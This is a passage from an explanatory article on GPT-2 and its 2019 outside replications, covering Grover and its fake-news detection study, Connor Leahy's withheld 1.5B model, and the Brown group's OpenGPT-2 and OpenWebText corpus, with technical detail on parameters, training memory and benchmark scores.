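# Outside replications and larger successors of GPT-2 in 2019

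## What OpenAI published in February 2019 and what it held back

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text one fragment at a time. OpenAI, an artificial-intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. OpenAI released only a much smaller version that day, citing the risk of misuse, and withheld the largest for nine months. During that time, an undergraduate in Munich and two recent master's graduates of Brown University trained models of the same size, and the chip maker NVIDIA trained one of the same design with 8.3 billion parameters. Their work is evidence of how long a laboratory can keep a model to itself after describing it in public.

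### Predicting the next token

GPT-2 works on tokens, fragments of text that are often a whole common word and sometimes only a piece of a rare one. OpenAI built the model's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges pairs that often occur together. Since any text is a string of bytes, the model can assign a probability to any text, and OpenAI could run it on tests that other researchers had prepared for other models.

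During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product, p(s₁, …, sₙ) = ∏ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), and training adjusts the parameters to raise it over a large body of text. The text needs no labels, because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), the GPT-2 paper, rests on the idea that a large enough model trained this way will also learn tasks such as translation and question answering, since ordinary web pages contain examples of people doing them.

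Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. It is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gave the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and e to the power of 1.39 is 4. On this text, the model did as well as one that gave equal probability to four candidates at every step. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

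The network that produces these probabilities is a transformer, a 2017 design. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2), and the network adds a second vector marking the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates the vector at every position with a weighted mixture of the vectors at earlier positions, and the weights depend on what those vectors contain. According to Hugging Face, a company that distributes models, a mask hides the later positions; without it, the model could copy the token it is supposed to predict. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary and turns the results into 50,257 probabilities.

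### Four sizes and a counting error

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, which differ in number of layers and in width (the length of the vectors). OpenAI later replaced the parameter counts that Radford and colleagues had reported. In a note in its code repository, it attributed the original figures to "an error" without saying what the error was. The models did not change, so "117M" and "124M" in later writing refer to the same model.

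| Size in the paper | Corrected size | Layers | Width | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 124M | 12 | 768 | 37.50 | 35.13 | 45.99% |
| 345M | 355M | 24 | 1,024 | 26.37 | 15.60 | 55.48% |
| 762M | 774M | 36 | 1,280 | 22.05 | 10.87 | 60.12% |
| 1,542M | 1,558M | 48 | 1,600 | 17.48 | 8.63 | 63.24% |

Readers can check the corrected figures using the layer counts and widths in the paper. If the width is d, self-attention uses four d × d tables of numbers, or 4d² parameters. The feed-forward network expands each vector to four times its length and then shrinks it back, using 4d² parameters for each step. Each layer therefore has about 12d² parameters. The largest model has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so its layers have about 12 × 48 × 1,600², or 1,475 million, parameters. The table of token vectors adds 50,257 × 1,600,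 or 80 million, and the vectors for 1,024 positions add under 2 million. Small correction terms in each layer add about 1 million more, for a total of 1,558 million. The output step adds no parameters because it reuses the table of token vectors.

The same sum for the smallest model gives 124,439,808 parameters, the total that the programmer Giles Thomas breaks down part by part in *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*. Most of the parameters come from the 12d² term, so a model's size grows in proportion to its number of layers and to the square of its width.

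### Why 1.5 billion parameters strained a chip

Training a model takes much more memory than storing its parameters (weights). For each parameter, the computer also stores a gradient, the direction and size of the change that would reduce the prediction error. Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into updates, keeps two more numbers per parameter, a running average of the gradient and one of its square. At full precision, the parameter and these three numbers take 4 bytes each, or 16 bytes in total. A model with 1,558 million parameters therefore needs about 25 GB, plus memory for the intermediate results of every layer.

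Engineers often save memory by computing with 16-bit numbers, but this does not reduce the total when they train with Adam. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) counts 2 bytes for each 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a full-precision master copy of the weight and 4 for each of Adam's two averages, which again makes 16. According to *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on cutting the memory that training needs, GPT-2's weights alone fit into 3 GB at 16 bits, while training takes at least 24 GB. One good graphics card could run GPT-2, but even a card with 32 GB could not train it in the standard software of the day.

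To fit the model in memory, an outsider could split one copy among several processors or choose an optimizer that stores less than Adam does. Connor Leahy, the Munich undergraduate, took the second approach and described it in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, which he posted as ConnorJL. He could not fit the model and Adam onto a v3 TPU, one of Google's machine-learning chips, even at 16 bits, and wrote that he had "no idea" how OpenAI had done so. Training also needed many chips for computation, because Radford and colleagues used batches of 512 sequences and a context of 1,024 tokens, so a single update could process half a million tokens.

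### The scores that a copy would have to match

OpenAI tested GPT-2 "zero-shot", meaning without any further training for each test. Later comparisons mostly use two of these tests. WikiText-103 is a set of Wikipedia articles, and the score is the model's perplexity on the portion set aside for testing. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of each passage, and the passages were chosen so that a person needs at least 50 tokens of preceding text to get the word right.

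The 1.5B model set records on seven of the eight datasets it was tested on. Its perplexity on WikiText-103 was 17.48, compared with the previous record of 18.3. On LAMBADA, its perplexity was 8.63, compared with a previous record of 99.8, and its accuracy was 63.24%, compared with 59.23%. It fell short on the One Billion Word Benchmark, where its perplexity was 42.16 and the record was 21.8. Radford and colleagues partly attributed this gap to the benchmark's shuffling of sentences, which removes long-range structure.

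These figures depend on how OpenAI ran the tests. The 63.24% accuracy was measured with a filter that stops the model from ending a passage on a very common word such as "the". Without the filter, accuracy is 52.66%. Before measuring perplexity, OpenAI undid some of the odd formatting in the test texts, such as punctuation split off from words, which improved the scores by 2.5 to 5 points. It also averaged the error over the customary unit for each test (word, character or byte) rather than over GPT-2's own tokens.

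Memorised test material explains little of GPT-2's results. Radford and colleagues found that 2.42% of the eight-token sequences in WikiText-103's test articles also appeared in GPT-2's training text, while 9.09% appeared in WikiText-103's own training articles. Excluding every LAMBADA passage with any overlap raised perplexity only from 8.6 to 8.7.

### The recipe and its gaps

Besides the paper, OpenAI released the smallest model's weights and the code for generating text from it. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was not releasing "the dataset, training code, or GPT‑2 model weights", where "weights" meant those of the larger models. It released the two middle sizes in May and August.

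The dataset, WebText, was the more replaceable of these because OpenAI described in its paper how it gathered the text. Reddit is a site where users post links and vote on them, and OpenAI collected every outgoing link that had earned at least 3 karma, Reddit's points. It used the votes as an inexpensive substitute for human editors. There were 45 million links, none from after December 2017. OpenAI extracted the text from the pages with two public tools, Dragnet and Newspaper, then removed duplicates and applied some rule-based cleaning. It also removed Wikipedia, because so many tests use it, and pages not in English. This left slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text. The links were public and the tools were free, so a patient outsider could gather a similar corpus. It would not be identical, because OpenAI did not fully describe its cleaning rules in the paper and web pages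 change or vanish.

The paper describes the network more fully than the training. Radford and colleagues said that the network "largely follows" OpenAI's earlier GPT model and listed the changes, down to a rescaling of some starting weights by 1/√N, where N is the number of residual layers (layers whose output is added to their input). They did not name the optimizer or mention dropout, the practice of randomly switching off parts of a network during training so that it does not depend too much on any of them. They said they had tuned the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, by hand for the best perplexity on a held-out 5% of WebText, but they did not print the values or the schedule by which the rate changed during training. They thanked Google staff for help with the training infrastructure but did not say how many chips they had used or for how long. They wrote that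 perplexity on the held-out text was still improving with more training, but did not say how much training they had done.

Leahy ran into most of these gaps. He was unsure of the dropout and the learning-rate schedule, and he had to guess how OpenAI had fed documents to the model (he assumed it had joined them end to end, with a marker between them). Some of the uncertainty remained after OpenAI published the largest weights in November 2019, because weights do not record how long their training lasted. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (July 2026), Thomas still had to infer this, and his best inference was that OpenAI had trained on much more data than current theory recommends for models of that size.

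OpenAI said it withheld the model because it feared that people would use such models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples were misleading news articles, the impersonation of others online, and spam and phishing. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce and publish its results. It expected holding back the model to limit "the initial set of organizations" able to do so and give the field time to discuss the consequences, a prediction that outside replication attempts then tested. MIT Technology Review found a mixed response to the policy among researchers.

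### Same design, same data, same scores

Writers on GPT-2 have used "replicated" for at least three achievements, so whether an attempt succeeded depends on which one is meant. The first is training a network with the same design, 48 layers of width 1,600, which is easy to check. The second is following the same data recipe by gathering links from Reddit under the published rules. The third is matching or coming close to GPT-2's scores of 17.48 on WikiText-103 and 8.63 on LAMBADA. Only the third is evidence that outsiders had the ability OpenAI was worried about, and achieving the first two does not guarantee it.

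A model can match GPT-2's size and still perform much worse, as Leahy's did. He trained it on text that he had scraped from Reddit links himself, using hardware that he believed was at least equal to OpenAI's. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*, he reported a LAMBADA perplexity of 109.47, which is worse than the 35.13 of the smallest GPT-2, a model anyone could already download. OpenAI's own staff nonetheless counted his model as a replication. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that students in Munich and at Brown had "replicated GPT-2". OpenAI also said in August 2019 that it had spoken with "more than five groups who have replicated GPT‑2", but gave no scores for any of them. These statements are good evidence that several teams could train a network of this kind, but they don't show how well the networks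 worked.

In *Reproducing GPT2 125M* (2025), the blogger suzyahyah trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model on a public imitation of WebText. The copy matched OpenAI's model on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a described scene continues, but not on LAMBADA or WikiText perplexity. Some of Thomas's models predicted held-out text better than OpenAI's small model did, but did worse once he had trained them further to follow instructions. He suspected that the difference came from how long OpenAI had trained its model, a detail missing from OpenAI's paper.

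## The first two outside attempts: Grover and Connor Leahy's model, May to June 2019

Despite the gaps in OpenAI's recipe, within four months of the announcement outsiders had trained two networks with 1.5 billion parameters based on GPT-2's design. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, trained Grover, and Leahy trained the other alone. The two runs nominally used the same amount of computing on the same type of chip. Grover wrote news articles that could pass for real ones, while Leahy's model performed worse than even the smallest GPT-2.

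### Grover, a GPT-2 for news articles

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) described Grover at the end of May, three and a half months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. The researchers wanted to know how well a propagandist could automate false news and how well a defender could spot it, and had little interest in copying GPT-2 for its own sake. They followed the computer security practice of threat modelling, in which researchers build the attack themselves in order to design a defence. GPT-2 suited this poorly because users usually steer it by writing the opening of the text by hand, which gives only rough control and leaves a human-written passage at the start of every fake.

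Grover uses GPT-2's architecture and vocabulary. The team trained three sizes: Grover-Base with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, Grover-Large with 24 layers and 355 million, and Grover-Mega with 48 layers and 1.5 billion. Each has the same number of layers as the GPT-2 model of that size.

The team deliberately used different training text from OpenAI's. They built RealNews, a corpus of news articles, from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. They kept pages from the 5,000 news sites that Google News indexed and extracted each article's text, headline, date and authors with Newspaper, one of the two extraction tools OpenAI had used. Training articles came from the copies made between December 2016 and March 2019. After removing duplicates, the team had 120 GB of text, three times as much as WebText. For testing they used articles published in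 April 2019, which kept the test articles out of the training text.

Grover divides an article into five fields, whereas GPT-2 treats a document as one run of text. The fields are the website's domain (which stands in for a publication's style), the date, the authors, the headline and the body. One special marker opens each field and another closes it. To generate a field, the user fills in some of the others and adds the opening marker for the one they want, and the model writes until it produces the closing marker. Given a newspaper's domain, a date and the headline "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", Grover writes the article. It can then generate an author's name, followed by a new headline that fits the article better.

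Grover predicts each token only from earlier ones, so a fixed order with the body last would never have taught it to write a headline for a finished body. Using every possible order of the five fields would have meant 5! = 120 arrangements. Zellers and colleagues instead split each article's fields at random into two groups, sorted each group into a standard order, and trained the model on one group followed by the other. Because each field falls into one of two groups, there are at most 2⁵ = 32 arrangements, and any field can still come after the rest. They also dropped individual fields 10% of the time, and everything except the body 35% of the time, so that the model would learn to write without metadata.

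The Grover team published most of the training figures that OpenAI had left out for GPT-2. Grover-Mega trained for two weeks on 256 TPU v3 cores. It went through 800,000 updates, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 420 billion tokens, or roughly 20 passes through RealNews. The learning rate rose steadily to 0.0001 over the first 10,000 updates and then fell. The team put the cost of the run at $25,000.

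Like Leahy, the Grover team used Adafactor to save memory, because Adam would have made training Grover-Mega "all but impossible". Adam keeps a running average of the squared gradient for every parameter. Adafactor instead keeps two lists for each table of parameters, one with a number per row and one with a number per column, and estimates each entry from its row and column. For a feed-forward table with 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, as found in a model of this size, Adam stores 10,240,000 numbers for this average and Adafactor stores 8,000. Over the whole model, this saves about 6 GB of the 25 GB that training with Adam requires. Adam's other running average, of the gradient itself, takes another 6 GB, which can also be saved if training works without it.

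On the April 2019 articles, Grover-Mega reached a perplexity of 8.7 when given the metadata. Including metadata lowered Grover's perplexity by 0.6 to 0.9 points. Grover-Base and Grover-Large both had perplexities more than 5 points lower than the GPT-2 models of the same size. Zellers and colleagues thought this might be because WebText contains much that is not news. The comparison stopped at 355 million parameters because OpenAI had not released a larger model.

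These scores show that the training worked, but not that Grover matched GPT-2, because the team tested it on news, the kind of text it had trained on, and reported no results for WikiText-103 or LAMBADA. The 8.7 is close to GPT-2's 8.63 on LAMBADA, but the tests are different and the similarity is a coincidence. Grover replicates GPT-2's design at full size, with a different corpus and purpose.

### How well people and programs spotted its articles

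The team first had people rate Grover's writing. They took articles from mainstream sites such as Reuters and the Guardian and from sites known for propaganda such as Infowars and Natural News, and had Grover-Mega write its own version of each from the same metadata. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then scored 100 articles of each kind from 1 to 3, with three workers to an article. Grover's mainstream news scored lower than the human-written articles, but its propaganda scored higher, with the average trustworthiness rating rising from 2.19 to 2.42, a statistically significant increase. The workers were asked whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, and the team acknowledged that this question emphasises style. The result is therefore good evidence that Grover could make propaganda sound more like reputable news, but weaker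 evidence that readers would have believed the claims.

The team then tested whether programs could detect Grover's articles. They had Grover write bodies for 10,000 articles from April 2019 and combined these with 10,000 articles written by people. They trained a detector on 5,000 of each, used another 2,000 articles for tuning, and measured accuracy on the remaining 8,000. In the harder test, the detector was given one article at a time and had to label it human or machine. In the easier test, it was given a real article and a fake one with the same metadata and had to identify which was which.

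Most of the detectors were language models. To turn Grover into a detector, the team added a marker at the end of each article and trained one small extra layer to classify the article from the vector that the network computed at that position. They did the same with the two GPT-2 models then available. The other detectors were BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions at once and that researchers favoured for classification, and FastText, a much simpler program that classifies text by the short word sequences in it. The table gives accuracy on single articles, where guessing would score 50%.

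| Detector | Parameters | Against Grover-Mega | Against Grover-Large | Against Grover-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5B | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover-Large | 355M | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 | 355M | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT-Large | 340M | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| Grover-Base | 124M | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2 | 124M | 67.7% | 73.2% | 81.8% |
| BERT-Base | 110M | 67.2% | 75.0% | 82.0% |
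| FastText | 11M | 63.8% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

With pairs of articles, Grover-Mega picked out its own work 98.8% of the time.

The team's headline claim is that Grover reached 92% accuracy, against 73% for the best existing detectors. The 73% slightly overstates the rivals, the best of which scored 70.1% against Grover-Mega on single articles. Much of the gap comes from size, since Grover-Mega had more than four times as many parameters as any rival. At 355 million parameters, Grover led GPT-2 by 9.4 points, and enlarging Grover to 1.5 billion added another 12.1. The lead at the smaller size is the more interesting one. Grover-Large also beat BERT by 11.5 points, even though BERT had been trained for an extra 50,000 updates on RealNews to adapt it to news.

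Zellers and colleagues attributed the advantage to how the fakes are generated. A language model trains only on text by people, but when it writes, each token it picks becomes part of the context for the next, so small oddities build up and the text drifts away from what a person would write. They found that as an article went on, Grover assigned lower and lower probabilities to text it had sampled freely, and the gap to human text widened.

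The usual remedy is nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at every step and chooses among those that together hold, say, 96% of the probability. This improves the text but makes it detectable in another way, because people sometimes use the unlikely words that the sampler discards. If each token in a human text has a 96% chance of falling within the model's top 96%, the chance that 100 tokens in a row all do is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or under 2%, and for a whole article it is practically zero. A detector can detect the absence of rare words if it and the generator assign low probability to the same words, and a copy of the generator is the closest match. Detection was hardest when the sampler kept between 94% and 98% of the probability, where neither the drift nor the missing words stood out much.

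This explanation also suggests that the result might be narrow. In the main experiment, the detector started from a copy of Grover-Mega saved after 700,000 updates, and the generator was the same model after 800,000. The team used different copies to keep the two apart, but they still shared the first 700,000 updates, and an actual defender is unlikely to have a model so closely related to a propagandist's. However, a Grover detector trained only on Grover's articles also flagged articles by the 1.5B GPT-2 with 96% accuracy, so the method did carry over to a model with the same design and different training data.

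The detector's accuracy also depended on its training examples. With only a few articles from Grover-Mega, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Adding articles from the weaker Grover-Large raised it to about 78%, and it approached 92% only as more of the examples came from Grover-Mega. The team thought platforms would be able to collect fakes from accounts they had blocked but would have few from new ones.

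Even 92% accuracy would cause trouble on a large site. If one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector erred equally often on both kinds, then among 1,000 articles it would catch 9 of the 10 fakes and wrongly flag about 79 real ones. For this reason, the team wanted people to check the detector's verdicts. It also warned on the project's web page, *Grover* (2019), that accuracy "might degrade in practice". Some evidence of this soon came from tests on text other than news. According to *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020), a separate group, Adelani and colleagues, found that neither Grover nor GPT-2 could accurately detect fake product reviews.

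### Why the team released it

Zellers and colleagues concluded from their experiment that if a model is the best detector of its own text, a laboratory that withholds its generator also withholds the best defence against it. OpenAI had argued the opposite, that withholding a strong generator would protect the public. Yejin Choi, a University of Washington professor on the team, told the technology news site GeekWire that "we have to be one step ahead of potential misuse".

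Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student and the paper's first author, added two arguments in *Why We Released Grover*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient. He thought the danger was limited for now, because Grover could not yet match a human journalist's quality over several paragraphs and a propagandist would need a lot of human labour to keep it on message. He also thought that withholding the model would hardly slow a serious adversary, who could afford to train a larger one. He considered letting researchers query a model without holding its weights, but rejected this compromise because he expected it either to fail to stop misuse or to hinder research on defences.

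The argument supports giving the model to people who build detectors, but not obviously to everyone. The team's first release reflected this. In June 2019 it published the code and the weights of the two smaller models, and it sent Grover-Mega only to researchers who applied, more than 30 teams by the time of Zellers's essay. Zellers disliked this arrangement because checking each applicant took time and because his team had made up the rules by itself, so another group with a larger model could make up different ones. He suggested that the field might let a paper's reviewers vote on whether its authors should release the weights.

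The restriction on Grover-Mega was incomplete from the start, because the team also ran a public demonstration on the web. *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector*, one enthusiast's record of a late night spent with the demonstration, describes it as something like "a back door to the full-size GPT-2". The team briefly swapped in a smaller model and then restored the large one. On 17 September 2019 it dropped the application form and let anyone download Grover-Mega. Other groups had already published large models, and the team saw little harm in adding its own. OpenAI released the 1.5B GPT-2 seven weeks later.

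### Leahy's run

Leahy was studying computer science at the Technical University of Munich and had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he wrote that he had never used a TPU or a transformer before. He estimated that the project took about 200 hours, mostly in April and May 2019. Google lent him TPUs for free through the TensorFlow Research Cloud. Whenever he ran short of computing power, he told the programme's staff, who usually gave him more, and he eventually had access to a pod with 512 v3 cores. The pod was preemptible, meaning Google could take it back at any time, and his training run stopped and restarted over about a week.

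Leahy trained three models. One copied the smallest GPT-2. Another, called PrettyBig, was slightly larger than the 345M model that OpenAI had released in May. He published these two together, noting that PrettyBig was now the largest GPT-2-style model the public could download. He held back the third, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

Leahy followed OpenAI's description of its training text where it gave details. He started with the OpenWebText scraping code (which is separate from the corpus of the same name that the Brown University group published in August) and a pre-filtered list of Reddit links. He extracted the text with Newspaper alone, while OpenAI had also used Dragnet, and his links ran later than OpenAI's cut-off of December 2017. He cleaned up irregular characters and removed texts shorter than about 20 tokens.

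Two of Leahy's other choices had no basis in OpenAI's paper. 70% of the time, his program fed the model only texts of at least 512 tokens, a choice he described as "artistic freedom". He named this input "longbiased". He also saw little reason to set text aside for testing, so he trained on all of the long texts, and left out part of the shorter ones only because he forgot to include them.

When Leahy announced his model in early June, he published scores and sample texts to show what it could do, but both were unreliable. He later explained in *Addendum* that he had let the training and test data mix, which inflates scores because the model has trained on some of the test data, and that he had used measures whose mathematics he did not understand. The samples came from a version saved about halfway through training. He blamed haste, saying he had "got cold feet" when he realised what he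 might have made and had assumed that the same hardware and similar code would give the same result.

OpenAI then helped Leahy measure the model properly. He reported perplexities on LAMBADA and on two tests of ordinary prediction, WikiText-2 (a smaller relative of WikiText-103) and the Penn Treebank (an older collection of newspaper text). Perplexity is e raised to the average error per token, so the natural logarithm of the ratio between two perplexities is the difference in average error, in nats.

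| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model | Ratio | Extra error per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 2.3 | 0.85 nats |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 12.7 | 2.54 nats |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 5.5 | 1.71 nats |

An extra 0.85 nats means that Leahy's model typically gave the correct next token 43% of the probability that GPT-2 gave it. The figure was 8% on LAMBADA, where Leahy's model trailed by almost twice the 1.40 nats that separate the smallest GPT-2 from the largest. Differences in test preparation are unlikely to explain these gaps, which range from 25 to 166 points of perplexity, because OpenAI's repairs to the formatting of test texts lowered perplexity by only 2.5 to 5 points.

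### What went wrong

Leahy never found out why his model fell short of GPT-2. In June he believed he had identified the "quirks" in his setup and that they would be easy to fix. But in the description he later attached to his code, a copy of which is on the software index Ecosyste.ms, he wrote that he had not been able to reproduce GPT-2's full performance, did not know why, and had not managed to find any bug.

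Grover narrows the possibilities, because the two runs had so much in common.

| | Grover-Mega | Leahy's 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 256 v3 TPU cores | 512 v3 TPU cores, with interruptions |
| Time | two weeks | about a week |
| Core-hours, on paper | 86,000 | 86,000 |
| Optimizer | Adafactor | Adafactor |
| Training text | 120 GB of news | pages linked on Reddit, weighted towards long ones |
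| Test text | articles newer than the training text | at first mixed with the training text |

The comparison with Grover makes a shortage of computing unlikely as the main cause of Leahy's weaker results, though he probably lost some of his 86,000 core-hours to interruptions. Adafactor cannot be the whole cause either, since Grover-Mega trained well with it. Grover's learning rate rose to 0.0001 over 10,000 updates, while the defaults in Leahy's code were 0.00025 and 2,000 updates. His code also switched off the running average of the gradient by default when a user chose Adafactor. If his large run used these values, it made larger updates to the weights earlier in training than Grover's did, which can damage the training of a large model. This is a plausible cause, but nobody has reported changing that one setting and training the model again.

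The effect of the data is harder to judge. Training on long texts 70% of the time should, if anything, have helped on LAMBADA, where the last word depends on a long passage, but LAMBADA was his worst result. His links and cleaning differed from OpenAI's, but he gathered his corpus from the same site by similar rules, so these differences alone seem unlikely to explain a thirteenfold gap. The training details he had to guess may also have differed, and a single run cannot separate the effects of so many changes.

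Zellers and colleagues had no more of OpenAI's training settings than Leahy did, but they chose their own and the model learned. The omission was therefore a weak barrier to people who already had the skill to train such models, but a serious one for a beginner, who had no reference run to compare with and couldn't tell a bad setting from a bug. The easiest protection would have been a trustworthy test. Leahy had already trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2, and OpenAI's version was available for comparison. He knew his copy was weaker, which he attributed to a shorter training run of a week on a single TPU. A careful comparison at that size might have exposed a fault before he spent a week on a pod, if his small and large models shared one.

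The Brown University group also reported, in *OpenGPT-2*, that it could not tell whether its rules for filtering web pages matched OpenAI's.

### The promise to publish on 1 July

When Leahy announced the 1.5B model, he said he would publish the weights on 1 July 2019 "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He set out his case in an essay of some 11,000 words and asked readers to change his mind. He disagreed with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 and thought that releasing similar models could push people to deal with online misinformation sooner. At that point he and his readers still believed the model was about as strong as OpenAI's.

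Six days later Leahy wrote that he would not publish the model. In between, he had talked for about an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI. He came away with a better opinion of how much the company had discussed its decision internally, and with some idea of how governments and intelligence agencies might view such a model, but he still intended to publish. A second conversation, with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of advanced AI, changed his mind.

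The argument that persuaded Leahy hardly depended on GPT-2. It was that someone will eventually build a model that is dangerous to release, and by then researchers will need to be in the habit of taking one another's safety concerns seriously. That habit forms in the early cases, including those where the concern turns out to be mistaken. Because careers and market share depend on publishing first, a laboratory that delays a release to study the risks gives up an advantage. If outsiders then reproduce the model and publish it anyway, the laboratory has done so for nothing, and the next one will not bother. Leahy concluded that delaying a release for safety checks should be normal and that others should respect the delay even when they think the concern is wrong. He still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2 itself.

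The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "unilateralist's curse" to a problem that arises when several groups can each take an action alone. The action happens if any one of them favours it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic group, even if all the others judge it harmful. If five groups each have a copy of a model, and each has an independent 10% chance of deciding to publish it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. One observer praised Leahy for avoiding this problem by asking other people first, when he could have overturned OpenAI's decision by himself.

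One commenter in an online discussion argued that withholding Leahy's model was purely symbolic, because it was weaker than the one OpenAI had released in February. The commenter said that publishing it would have had no effect on the world, though it might have helped people without corporate backing learn how such models work. The commenter also suspected that the attention of well-known people had swayed Leahy more than their reasons had, and that a principled refusal was an attractive way out of an embarrassing result.

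Leahy conceded the first part. He said publicly that learning of the failure had at first made him more inclined to publish, since most of the safety worries had gone, and that his decision not to was "mostly symbolic". He meant it as a sign of good faith, because someone would succeed eventually and he wanted cooperation to be the default before that happened. In *Addendum* he also gave the practical reason that someone might save computing by continuing the training from his weights and end up with a stronger model. This is possible, but he offered no evidence for it, and starting from a faulty model might have saved very little.

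The suspicion about Leahy's motives is harder to settle, but the order of events is partial evidence against it. An hour of friendly attention from OpenAI, the most prestigious party involved, had not changed his decision. A second critic accepted his reasons but thought he should have written to OpenAI privately before setting a public deadline. However, Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have contacted Leahy if the announcement had been private, so Leahy would have missed the argument that persuaded him.

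The episode is a weak test of whether voluntary restraint can keep a copy from being released, because Leahy's model had little value and he gave up little by withholding it. He withheld it until November, when OpenAI released its own 1.5B model, and then published his, which he described as "inferior". He later helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained and published larger models.

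## OpenGPT-2 and the OpenWebText corpus, August 2019

After Leahy decided in June not to publish, the public still had no model of GPT-2's full size to download. In late August, days after OpenAI released its 774M version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released OpenGPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Gokaslan and Cohen had just finished master's degrees in computer science at Brown University, and they wrote up the model with two Brown professors, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex. OpenGPT-2 was available weeks before Grover-Mega and more than two months before OpenAI's own 1.5B model.

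The group also published the model's training text, the OpenWebText corpus. OpenAI's November release overshadowed the model, but researchers were still using the corpus five years later.

### From Reddit links to 8 million documents

Gokaslan and Cohen followed OpenAI's published description of WebText as far as it went and then made their own choices. They began with a modified version of the OpenWebText scraping code, which Leahy had also used. Gokaslan and Cohen (2019), in *OpenWebText Corpus*, set out most of the steps, and their post about the model supplies the rest:

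1. They extracted the links from a public archive of Reddit posts and kept those with more than 3 upvotes.
2. They dropped repeated links, links to Wikipedia, and links to files unlikely to contain usable text, such as videos and PDFs.
3. They shuffled the remaining links and divided them among several machines, which downloaded the pages in parallel.
4. They extracted the text of each page with Newspaper.
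5. They identified the language of each page with FastText, the same simple classifier that had come last among Grover's detectors, and discarded pages not in English.
6. They removed near-duplicates.
7. They removed documents shorter than 128 tokens, which they had found to be less coherent.

This left 8,013,769 documents and about 40 GB of text, or roughly 5,000 bytes per document. WebText is about the same size.

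### How to find near-duplicates among millions of pages

Hundreds of sites may carry the same news agency story, each with a different headline or closing line, so a search for identical pages would miss most of the copies. The Brown group instead compared the 5-grams (runs of five consecutive items, such as words) in each document.

The sentences "The mayor opened the new bridge on Monday" and "The mayor opened the new bridge on Tuesday" each have eight words and therefore four 5-grams. They share the first three, out of five distinct 5-grams in total, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. This is above the group's threshold of 0.5, so they would count as near-duplicates. Two pages of equal length reach 0.5 when two thirds of the 5-grams in each also appear in the other. The rule therefore catches lightly edited copies but not two articles that merely quote the same speech.

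Comparing every pair would take far too long, since 8 million documents form about 32 trillion pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most comparisons by grouping documents so that similar ones tend to land together. The Brown group used a version called MinHash, according to *WebText Background* in the documentation of OpenWebText2, a later corpus.

A hash function turns any piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. MinHash applies one to every 5-gram in a document and keeps only the smallest result. Suppose the three 5-grams that the mayor sentences share get the numbers 62, 17 and 40, the Monday one gets 85 and the Tuesday one gets 9. The smallest number is then 17 for the first sentence and 9 for the second, so they don't match. A different hash function might give 31, 74 and 8 to the shared 5-grams, 55 to Monday's and 90 to Tuesday's. The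 smallest number would then be 8 for both sentences.

Each of the five distinct 5-grams is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the two sentences match when one of the three they share gets it. Across many hash functions, they match 60% of the time, which is their similarity. A short list of these minimums can therefore stand in for a whole document.

The program then cuts each list into bands and compares only documents that agree on every number in at least one band. With 100 minimums in 20 bands of five, for example, the chance that two documents with similarity s are compared is 1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰. That is 80% at a similarity of 0.6 and over 99.9% at 0.8, but only 0.6% at 0.2. The method misses some near-duplicates but skips nearly all comparisons between dissimilar documents.

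### How close it came to WebText

The corpus matches WebText in size and in its source, but the contents differ more than those totals suggest.

| | WebText | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | slightly over 8 million | 8,013,769 |
| Reddit score required | at least 3 | more than 3 |
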